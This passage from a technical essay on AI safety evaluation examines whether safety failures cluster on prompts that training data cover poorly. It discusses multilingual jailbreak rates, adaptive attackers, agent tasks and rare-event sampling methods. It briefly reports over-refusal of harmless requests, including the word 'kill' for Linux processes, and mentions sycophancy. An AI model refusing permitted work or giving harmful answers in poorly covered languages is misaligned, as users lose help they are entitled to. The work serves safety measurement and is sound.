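The mix of harms also varies. For *LLM360 K2* (2025), which documents an open 65-billion-parameter model, experts and 54 annotators wrote prompts covering more than 120 categories and eight types of attack. In OpenAI's experiments for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), 67% of the safety-related prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest included hateful and sexual content.

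### Plainly worded harmful requests

If 3% of deployment messages are harmful and half of the training prompts are, the density ratio for harmful requests is 0.06. With WildChat's 6% and the training set that is 34% harmful, it is 0.18. In both cases, harmful requests make up a far larger share of the training data than of deployment messages, which is the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

However, these sets are only part of what a developer trains on. If a developer mixed the 1,844 harmful prompts into a million ordinary ones, they would make up 0.18% of the total, and a deployment share of 2.9% would be about 16 times as large. A ratio of 16 would cause little trouble for estimation or weighting, because the random error in a count of 1,844 is only about 2%.

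The training data could still cover individual topics thinly. Suicidal messages would have a ratio of 100 only if they made up one in 200,000 training prompts, and a developer that treats suicide as a priority, as OpenAI does, is unlikely to include so few. For biological weapons, a single example in 100,000 training prompts would bring the ratio down to about 0.9, if the contractor figure holds for deployment. As with the obscure industrial toxin, the ratio would be unremarkable, but the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

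The ratio for a whole topic can also hide large differences between individual prompts, as the near-perfect classifier in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* showed. A developer may have thousands of requests about malware, none of which sound like a real user's.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Harmful requests in languages other than English fit premise 3 better. The public safety sets that the K2 developers added to their own data are entirely or mainly in English. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, pooled prompts from eleven public sources to study unsafe reasoning, then removed the non-English prompts and those of unusual length. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* excluded a multilingual source as unsuitable for its set of harmful prompts.

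Such filters make experiments cleaner, but where overlap is thin, they can remove it entirely. Suppose Portuguese requests make up 1% of a pool of harmful prompts and 5% of the harmful prompts in deployment. The ratio of deployment to pool frequency is then 5, which a developer could correct for fairly easily. If a filter removes the Portuguese requests from the pool, there is no longer a finite ratio to correct with.

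Length can separate the two distributions just as completely. The longest prompt in the BeaverTails sample has 139 tokens, while half of the multi-turn conversations have at least 2,097. *TRACE* aims to make multi-turn conversations safer, but it includes no multi-turn dialogue in training and explicitly assumes that the results will carry over.

Longer conversations are common in use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 33% of its WildChat sample had three or more user turns. But some safety sets cover such conversations. One set used for K2 contains 30,000 multi-turn tasks and 60,000 single-turn ones, roughly the same proportion. The gap is therefore specific to particular training sets, and a developer can close it by collecting different data or generating the missing formats. For example, to test its voice models,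 OpenAI writes prompts for rare or hard-to-sample situations and converts them to speech.

An embedding that places translations close together would give a Portuguese request for malware the same density ratio as English requests for malware. As with the dangerous recipe written as a scene in a play, sharing one ratio is appropriate only if the model responds to the Portuguese and English requests in the same way.

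### Long agent tasks

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools such as a browser or a code editor over many steps, are probably the strongest example for premise 3. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each result adds just 0.05 nats of evidence that the task came from deployment rather than training, 200 results add 10 nats, which is a density ratio of about 22,000. The public safety sets used for K2 consist of instructions and chat dialogues, which look very different from agent tasks.

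The share of such tasks in deployment is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT figures leave out business accounts, developers' own applications and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), where much of the agent work probably happens.

Sheahan and Carroll provide indirect evidence of a gap. They took WildChat conversations, had recent OpenAI models write new final responses, and compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate in real ChatGPT traffic. For the six kinds most closely tied to agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors in the WildChat rates were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. They point out that WildChat's short conversations contain little agent work.

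That figure probably overstates the difference between the prompts, though. When Williams and colleagues made forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations, most of their largest errors came from failing to reproduce the software around the model, not from a change in what users asked. For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser tool as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Sheahan and Carroll may have had similar trouble with tools.

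A developer can narrow the gap by simulating the tools. Williams and colleagues replayed coding tasks from OpenAI employees, with a language model supplying the results of tool calls. A second model had to pick the real continuation of each task from a pair, one real and one simulated. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still spot differences. The test shows that simulated continuations can overlap with real ones, but it began from real tasks, and a developer still needs realistic tasks to start from.

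### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Most harmless look-alikes aren't safety-critical, but some are. A refusal could do serious harm if a nurse is asking how to treat an overdose.

The share of look-alikes in deployment depends on how close a resemblance must be to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that Anthropic trained to stop attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Most of these were probably harmless, and the count is uncertain by about a quarter.

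Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 are broader. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that respond to whole topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. Tech Jack Solutions cites early data from Anthropic in which a classifier triggered a switch to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Those sessions include some with harmful requests, and one session can contain many harmless messages, so 5% is a generous upper limit for harmless look-alikes on these topics.

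In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, look-alikes make up 18% of the training prompts. The ratio of deployment share to training share is 0.02 if they make up 0.38% of deployment prompts, and 0.27 if they make up 5%. The *TRACE* training set has no look-alikes, because its added instructions are ordinary ones, so no finite ratio exists. The first paper's look-alikes come from a collection of prompts that leading models wrongly refused, and may not resemble the ones people send.

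Across all four classes, then, the developer's choice of training data affects the ratio more than how rare the prompts are in use. Premise 3 is false for plain harmful requests in a typical safety set, but plausible for languages, conversation lengths and agent tasks that the set leaves out.

### Perplexity, distance and the density ratio

Another way to test the premise is to measure how unusual dangerous prompts are. Researchers who build defences often use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a language model. An average log-probability of −3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, and −8 gives about 3,000. Some automated attacks add a string of characters found by computer search. These strings often look like gibberish and have high perplexity, so a filter can catch them, but it does little against a harmful request in fluent English.

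Williams and colleagues measured unusualness more broadly by asking a model whether each of a large set of conversations came from real use or from a test. The model classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 99.99% of about 10,000 conversations from scheming evaluations, which check whether a model pursues hidden goals. Among conversations classified as real use, the density ratio between deployment and these evaluations is therefore about 94.6%/0.01%, or 9,500. The 0.01% represents roughly one conversation, so the ratio could easily be wrong by several times, but it is certainly large.

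The model relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions, and was given the responses as well as the prompts. Its success shows that researchers' tests differ from ordinary traffic, but doesn't show that dangerous prompts do. The result still matters for safety tuning, because a training set written in the same style as the tests would probably differ from ordinary traffic in the same way. When Williams and colleagues started from real conversations and generated only the last response, the model classified 5.12% as tests, almost the same rate as for real use.

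Perplexity is not a substitute for the density ratio. The log ratio is

log w(x) = log q(x) − log p(x)

whereas perplexity depends on the probability that a third distribution, the language model, gives the text. A prompt containing a long serial number has high perplexity wherever it appears. If people paste in serial numbers as often in deployment as in the training data, the ratio is 1. A plain question about last month's new phone has low perplexity and a huge ratio. If the language model happens to match deployment well, low probability means that q(x) is small, which by itself makes the ratio smaller.

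A developer could train one language model on deployment prompts and another on training prompts, then compare their log-probabilities for a prompt, just as one would to compute a response ratio. But small errors add up across tokens. If the difference in log-probability is off by 0.05 nats per token, the ratio for a 100-token prompt is wrong by a factor of about 150.

Distances between embeddings have a similar limitation. The distance from a prompt to the nearest training example gives a rough indication of p but none of q, so an obscure question that nobody asks can be as far away as a common one. Li and colleagues' defence instead compares a model's internal state with the average states for safe and unsafe text, and intervenes if the unsafe average is closer. It treats a state at distances of 2 and 1 from the two averages the same as one at 102 and 101, although the second is much further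 from anything the researchers collected.

### Dangerous prompts that read as ordinary text

Many dangerous prompts look ordinary. In work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI found that warning signs can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of such cases, in which the conversation as a whole can reveal a harmful intent but typically no single message does. Li and colleagues give an example in which even the whole prompt is innocent. A user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. One model's reasoning about the game was harmless, but the study's judges rated its answer unsafe.

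This is evidence against a simple form of premise 3, in which dangerous prompts stand out because they are strange. Overlap could still be thin, because ordinary messages can form an unusual combination. Suppose one message asks when a shop closes and another asks which employee locks up. If each appears independently in one conversation in a thousand, both appear in one in a million. A training set of 100,000 single messages would contain about 100 examples of each, and the ratio for either message could be 1, but the set would contain no examples of the dangerous combination.

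### When an adversary chooses the prompts

A density ratio compares two fixed distributions, but when prompts come from an attacker, the target distribution can depend on the model. An attacker can query the finished model, keep the prompts that work and discard the rest. If the developer trains on the successful prompts, the model changes and the attacker looks for new ones. A ratio estimated before release may therefore describe prompts that attackers have already abandoned.

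The prompts that draw harmful responses differ from model to model. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) ran 6,000 prompts through seven models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of them, but all seven responded harmfully to only 18. For 43 prompts, all three of Google's Gemma models responded harmfully and no other model did. An attacker who kept only the successful prompts would therefore collect a different set for each model, and sets for models from the same developer would share more prompts.

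OpenAI saw the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. One of its tests uses a fixed set of prompts from attacker models that were told to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused fewer of the prompts than Astra did, which OpenAI considers expected because the attackers designed the prompts to work on them. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against attackers that adapt during the conversation.

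Attackers also make the average failure rate less relevant. Importance weighting corrects an average over the target distribution, but an attacker needs only one success. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts will work with 63% probability. In OpenAI's adaptive test, the model passes only if every attempt within the attacker's budget fails. In the extreme case where an attacker can choose any distribution of prompts, the worst average loss is the loss on the single worst prompt. That loss doesn't depend on the source distribution, so even a perfect estimate of the density ratio would not help.

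The objection is much weaker for people who aren't trying to defeat the model. Someone in a crisis doesn't test which words get past the safeguards. The distribution of these users' messages does drift. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people brought more sensitive topics to ChatGPT over time, including health and mental health. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing tasks often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024, peaking at almost 54%. But a change from 54% to a third alters the density ratio by a factor of only 1.6, which is small compared with the gaps for languages and agent tasks.

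Williams and colleagues measured the effect of such drift by having GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's. Using one set of conversations instead of the other changed the estimated rate of misbehaviour by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. They caution that this may not hold if a new model can do things that earlier ones could not, since people would then start asking for them.

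The developer can change the target distribution too. Anthropic checks every request to its Fable models and sends many of the risky ones to a less capable Opus model. OpenAI has also rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. A request for an exploit may then be almost absent from one model's deployment and unusually common in another's, so the same prompt has a different density ratio for each model.

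Developers also train on prompts from automated attackers, which brings the training data closer to the attacks. If attackers send one message in 100,000 and known attacks make up 1% of the training set, the ratio for those attacks is 0.001, but a new kind of attack may have no training examples and therefore no finite ratio. To check whether robustness carries over to other attackers, OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed tests with an attacker it had not used for training.

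An attacker searches for prompts on which the model fails and does not directly care how well the training data cover them. The search leads to regions of thin overlap only if models fail most there.

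## Whether safety failures concentrate on rare inputs

The argument holds only if models fail more often on prompts that the training data cover poorly than on similar prompts that the data cover well. Evaluations that make the same requests in several languages come closest to testing this. Early evaluations found a very large gap in failure rates between English and less common languages, but recent ones find a much smaller gap. Researchers who sample a model thousands of times also find many failures on plainly worded English requests, which safety training sets probably cover best.

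### What a fair test needs

A fair test would keep the request the same and vary only how well the safety training data cover it. For example, a developer could tune two copies of a model on the same data, but remove the harmful Portuguese requests from the second copy's data. The developer would then send both the same harmful Portuguese requests. Both copies would understand Portuguese about equally well, so any difference in their failure rates would come from the missing examples. Keeping 1%, 10% or 50% of those examples would show how quickly failures increase as the prompt ratio rises.

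The closest evaluations compare languages within a finished model instead. The meaning of the request stays the same, but a language that is scarce in the safety data is usually scarce in the pretraining data too, so the amounts of both change at once. These studies also need enough responses in each language to estimate its failure rate separately. If a model gives no unsafe response in 75 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4%.

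### The same requests in different languages

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposes two reasons why safety tuning fails. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where pretraining gives the model an ability that safety tuning doesn't cover. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates both in terms of the domains of language that training covers.

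Mismatched generalisation is close to premise 3 but adds a condition. The model must have learned enough about a kind of input in pretraining to give a harmful answer, and too little in safety tuning to refuse. A model that has learned little of a language can't give much help in it, so failures should be most common on inputs that are only moderately rare.

The early results fit this hypothesis well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which harmful requests got past a model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in languages with little training data. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4. It also describes XSafety, a ten-language benchmark on which all four models tested gave significantly more unsafe responses outside English. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models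 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in widely used ones, even when users weren't seeking it.

More recent gaps are smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages. A classifier labelled none of the English responses unsafe, but 35 of the 375 others (9.3%). The rates ran from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. If language made no difference, the chance of all 35 falling outside English would be at most 0.2%. The paper describes the fall from 79% as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, before much of that period, and the two tests used different models.

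*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found a weaker pattern with MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. Every model gave harmful responses least often in English, but within any one model the differences between English and four less common languages were small enough to be due to chance. Language mainly affected how often responses were irrelevant or made no sense. When Deng and colleagues used the same set on GPT-3.5, 83% of the responses in Swahili were harmful.

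*IndicSafe* (2026) covers 12 South Asian languages and reports that the safety verdicts on a prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, the rate could be that low even if each language produced the usual verdict 84% of the time.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures how strongly a harmful prompt activates the internal pattern that goes with refusal in English. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, most combinations of model and language retained less than 10% of the English signal. This suggests a mechanism for mismatched generalisation, but it isn't a failure rate, because a model could refuse in Hausa through a different internal pattern.

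Developers have meanwhile extended their coverage to more languages. They claim that one guard model, which screens prompts and responses, now covers 17 languages and that another covers 119. Mismatched generalisation predicts the narrowing gap, although developers rarely publish how much safety data they have in each language. Much of the multilingual data is also machine-translated from English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites a finding that English-centred filters become much less accurate when researchers fully adapt prompts to African languages. A developer who records only the language of each prompt would therefore overestimate coverage.

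### Other explanations for the language gap

A model's weaker command of a language can raise or lower its measured failure rate. The rate can rise because the model doesn't recognise that a request is harmful, or fall because it tries to help but produces nothing usable. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in each of two languages, but half of its compliant answers in the second are unintelligible. The measured rates are then 20% and 10%, although the model is equally willing to help in both. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* dropped a set of copyright requests because the set measured capability instead of safety.

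*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the model two fixed answers and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. The model doesn't have to write anything, so bad grammar can't affect the result. But the model's preference between two supplied answers may not match what it would write for a user.

Graders may also be less reliable in the languages under test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites research in which language models grading in 28 languages had difficulty with harm that depends on context. In the Llama test, 24% of the Yoruba responses to one group of requests counted as unsafe, but that is six out of 25, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of all the non-English responses, about 19 of the 35 failures would be false positives.

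The choice of requests can by itself create a gap in failure rates between languages. Suppose a model fails on any request 10% of the time in every language, and a researcher builds a test set from requests that it refused in English. If the researcher reuses those English responses, the failure rate is zero in English and still 10% in the other languages. New English responses to the same requests would fail about 10% of the time too. Similarly, a test set of requests chosen because they defeated an earlier model overstates how often ordinary requests fail.

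Rewording a request within one language can also change how likely a model is to respond harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. The estimated probability of a harmful response often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the most harmful of the 25 versions, so this example exaggerates the typical effect. A study with one translation per request therefore can't separate the effect of language from that of wording. The training data may have covered some wordings better than others, but the experiment didn't measure that.

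### Failures on plain English requests

Angell and colleagues also tested 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without disguising them. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response. They then drew 10,000 random responses to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
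|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Safety training sets tend to overrepresent these plainly worded requests, so thin overlap is unlikely to explain most of the failures. More plausibly, tuning made harmful responses rare without eliminating them.

However, the right-hand column depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 in 100,000 safe responses, a model that never failed would appear to fail on 18% of requests, about the same as Olmo's result. If it wrongly flagged 10 in 100,000, the figure would be 63%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes. The models are also small, so the percentages may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

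Angell and colleagues ran a second test on harmless questions, measuring sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. They used only 20 questions for each trait, all of them leading questions that could prompt the behaviour, because ordinary questions would have produced it too rarely to measure. The test therefore shows that failures can occur on harmless questions, but not how often they occur in everyday use.

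A model can also fail by refusing too much. *IndicSafe* reports that some models refused harmless prompts in less common scripts and flagged politically sensitive topics too readily, while others missed unsafe responses. Poor coverage may therefore cause both excessive refusals and missed harms. If a model refused nearly everything in Sinhala, including a nurse's question about an overdose, a study that counts only harmful responses would rate it as safer in that language. Excessive refusal also occurs on common inputs. For example, some early chat models wouldn't explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

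### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The multilingual studies ask which inputs a model fails on. The repeated-sampling experiment asks how often it fails on one input. A service's overall failure rate combines the two:

overall failure rate = sum over prompts of q(x) × probability of a harmful response to x

A failure can be rare because few people send the prompt or because the model seldom responds to it harmfully.

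| Reason the failure is rare | Share of deployment prompts | Probability of a harmful response | Failures per billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare input | 0.0001% | 50% | 500 |
| Rare output | 5% | 0.001% | 500 |

A test with one response to each of 100,000 deployment prompts would probably miss both failures. It has a 90% chance of including no examples of the rare input. It would include about 5,000 examples of the common input, but there is a 95% chance that none of the responses to them would be harmful.

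The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A developer who finds a rare input that causes failures needs only a few responses to see the problem. When common prompts produce a bad response only rarely, the developer needs a very large number of responses or a better way to sample them. The training data may already contain thousands of these prompts with a ratio near 1, so better estimates of the prompt ratio wouldn't help.

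### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

For rare outputs, density ratios can be very useful. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a request once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who draws 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that refuses less often, and use response ratios to recover the original model's failure rate. The unsafe version is the source and the model under test is the target. The estimate is the average, over the sampled responses, of

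[π_tested(y given x)/π_unsafe(y given x)] × harm(y)

where harm(y) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.

In the ideal case, the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time and makes every harmful response 5,000 times more likely, so each harmful response has a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 500 contains about 250 of them, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that. Plain sampling would need about 5 million responses to be as precise.

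This is ordinary importance weighting, except that the researcher chooses the source. With class A, the rare dangerous request from the earlier examples, the developer had to use a source with almost no examples of the class, each with a weight of 100. Here the source produces many examples of the event that matters, and their weights are far below 1. Some safe responses may have enormous ratios because the unsafe version rarely gives them, but they add nothing to the estimate because their harm(y) is zero. The researcher can also compute every ratio from the two models. Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample size theorem still applies, but the researcher can reduce the divergence by choosing a better source.

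In practice, the method matched plain sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate rates of about 0.0001 from 500 responses. In the ideal case it would need 10,000 times fewer, so the real weights must be far from equal.

Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. The first is to sample each token from a mixture of the unsafe version and the tested model. If the tested model makes up half the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2, but the limit for a 100-token response is still about 10^30. The second is to use the unsafe version only for the start of a response and the tested model for the rest, where every ratio is exactly 1. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and apply them to all of them.

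They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful. The check therefore supports the method for rates down to about one in 10,000. It is much weaker evidence for lower estimates, such as the rate of one in eight million for Llama's response to the original wording.

### When the sampler misses some of the failures

Thin overlap can return if the sampler rarely produces some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. For example, suppose the tested model gives harmful responses in prose with probability 0.00009 and as lists with probability 0.00001. The unsafe version gives harmful lists half the time but harmful prose once in 10,000 responses. A sample of 500 will usually contain no harmful prose, and the estimate will be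 about 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. In about one sample in 20, a harmful prose response appears with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0018, 18 times the true rate.

Some samplers have to learn from examples of the failure, which are hard to find when the failure is rare. One of these, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, trains a function to score partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the failure, then concentrates on those with high scores. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method and Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B. Each method drew 1,024 responses per run, and the table gives the average estimate over five runs.

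| Type of request | Reference rate from 10,000 plain samples | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

For illegal goods, the learned sampler never produced a harmful response in any of the five runs. Plain sampling with the same budget would have produced about 13. An estimate of zero is especially misleading because it looks like evidence that the model is safe.

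Multilevel methods try to overcome the shortage of examples by replacing one very rare event with a series of more likely ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the small probability becomes a product of larger conditional probabilities. A probability of one in a billion becomes nine successive steps of one in ten. The method keeps the highest-scoring samples, makes new samples from them, raises the threshold and repeats. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng proposed an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in which lower early thresholds mean a learned sampler can find positive examples from the start. Multilevel methods require a score that rises gradually on the way to the failure, which a simple verdict of harmful or safe doesn't provide.

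The weighted ensemble generates many responses from the tested model in parallel, without a learned sampler or a density ratio. It pauses at intervals to sort the partial responses into groups. If one response out of 100 is in a promising group, it has a weight of 0.01. The method might replace it with ten copies that each have a weight of 0.001 and continue separately, while dropping some responses from crowded groups. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased however the researcher forms the groups, although bad groups make it noisier.

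Liu and colleagues also tested a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, their best version's estimates of that rate had a standard deviation of 0.000020, compared with the roughly 0.000029 that plain sampling would give. Both competing methods did worse than plain sampling, with 0.000043 for the learned sampler and 0.000037 for Angell and colleagues' method, even though about 45% of their samples were toxic. A method can therefore produce many failures and still give a poor estimate if the weights on those failures are very uneven.

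A sampler built for one definition of failure may also miss failures that only a broader definition includes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in a second test on stories and reused the samples, the two competing methods' estimates were about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble's estimates were mostly within a few percent, because it had sampled from the original model throughout.

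Yang and colleagues make a sampler for rare events by adjusting the model's own parameters. They guide the adjustment with a separate score that changes smoothly, so they don't need examples of the event. When the effective sample size falls, they strengthen a penalty for moving away from the original model. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the appearance of particular tokens at probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used to train the sampler. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The researchers chose events whose probabilities they could verify, but harmful behaviour is much harder to define and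 grade than the presence of a token.

### Rare inputs with a known distribution

Wu and Hilton studied model outputs that are rare across inputs. They draw a random input from an exactly specified distribution, and the model outputs its most probable next token, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate how often the output is one particular token, for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces this work, which was done at ARC. The organisation hopes such methods could help prevent worst-case behaviour.

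Their first approach is importance sampling over inputs. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then use a density ratio to correct for favoring those inputs. They can compute this ratio because they wrote down the input distribution, which a developer can't do for real users' prompts. According to Parulekar and Liu, the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so the estimate is again zero.

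The second approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but they often aren't, and Parulekar and Liu find that this tends to make the estimates for rare events too high.

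Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the activations instead. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did better than the strongest earlier one on models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because its errors were usually on the high side, which a developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer. Parulekar and Liu's method also has to fit a distribution to the activations it has seen, so any error in that fit affects its estimates. It hasn't been shown to work on large models or whole responses.

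### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rates of rare failures by blending the raw scores that a model and a less safe variant assign to each token, without using density ratios. A setting α runs from 0 for the less safe variant to 1 for the original model. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and find that once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model.

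Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using requests with which the model never complied in 100 attempts. The method had to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates of compliance. The importance sampling it was compared with also drew whole responses from the less safe variant, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

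*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates risk to larger numbers of prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a given behaviour, and in a large deployment the worst few prompts may account for most of the risk. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks as a power of the number of prompts.

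Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a 10^−6 probability of triggering the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−4 probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts would trigger the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set.

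They tested this with model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer because it takes little computation, but this can differ a good deal from the probability of any harmful answer.

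Angell and colleagues replace this stand-in with their estimates of the probability of any harmful response. If a share s of prompts exceeds some danger level, at least one of n new prompts will exceed it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Their forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They split 7,725 rewritten requests at random into an evaluation set and a deployment set, so nearly every original request had versions in both.

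Both forecasts assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so the prompt ratio is 1 everywhere. Class A breaks this assumption. If it makes up 0.00001 of the evaluation distribution, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of containing an example. Its deployment share is 0.001, so 100,000 deployment prompts would contain about 100 examples. If the model responds harmfully to a tenth of those, there would be about ten failures that could not be predicted from the trend among the other evaluation prompts.

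## Protecting poorly covered regions without relying on weights

### Adding examples of a known class

Weighting does little for class A because the developer has only about one class A example in 100,000 training prompts. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 more class A examples. The class then makes up 1,001 of 101,000 prompts, a share of about 0.0099. Its deployment share is still 0.001, so its density ratio falls from 100 to about 0.1. The ratio for everything else barely changes, from 0.999 to 1.009.

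The developer doesn't need to know the ratio to do this, and has no reason to weight the examples by the new ratio. At a weight of 0.1 each, the 1,001 examples would count for only about 100 in the loss. The developer could also hold back 300 of them for testing. If the model failed on none of those, the developer could be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts like these is below 1%.

The new examples don't have to match deployment closely. Suppose half of the class A requests in deployment are written as role-play, but only a tenth of the collected ones are. The ratio for the role-play requests is then 0.0005/0.00099, or about 0.5, which is harmless. But any form of the request missing from the collection is still unsupported, and the new prompts may all share the style of the few people who wrote them.

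### Defensive mixtures

A developer who doesn't know what is missing can use a defensive mixture, drawing a share e of the training prompts at random from deployment and the rest from the old source. The new density ratio is

q / [(1 − e)p + eq] ≤ 1/e

The limit holds because the denominator is at least eq. With e = 0.01, no ratio exceeds 100, and every region of the target has support. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends this practice.

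The second moment of the new ratio can't exceed 1/e either, so the effective sample size is at least e × n. For 100,000 prompts and e = 0.01, this lower bound is 1,000, which is also the number of deployment prompts in the mixture. The guarantee is therefore no better than what the developer would get by using those 1,000 prompts alone, though the actual effective sample size may be much larger.

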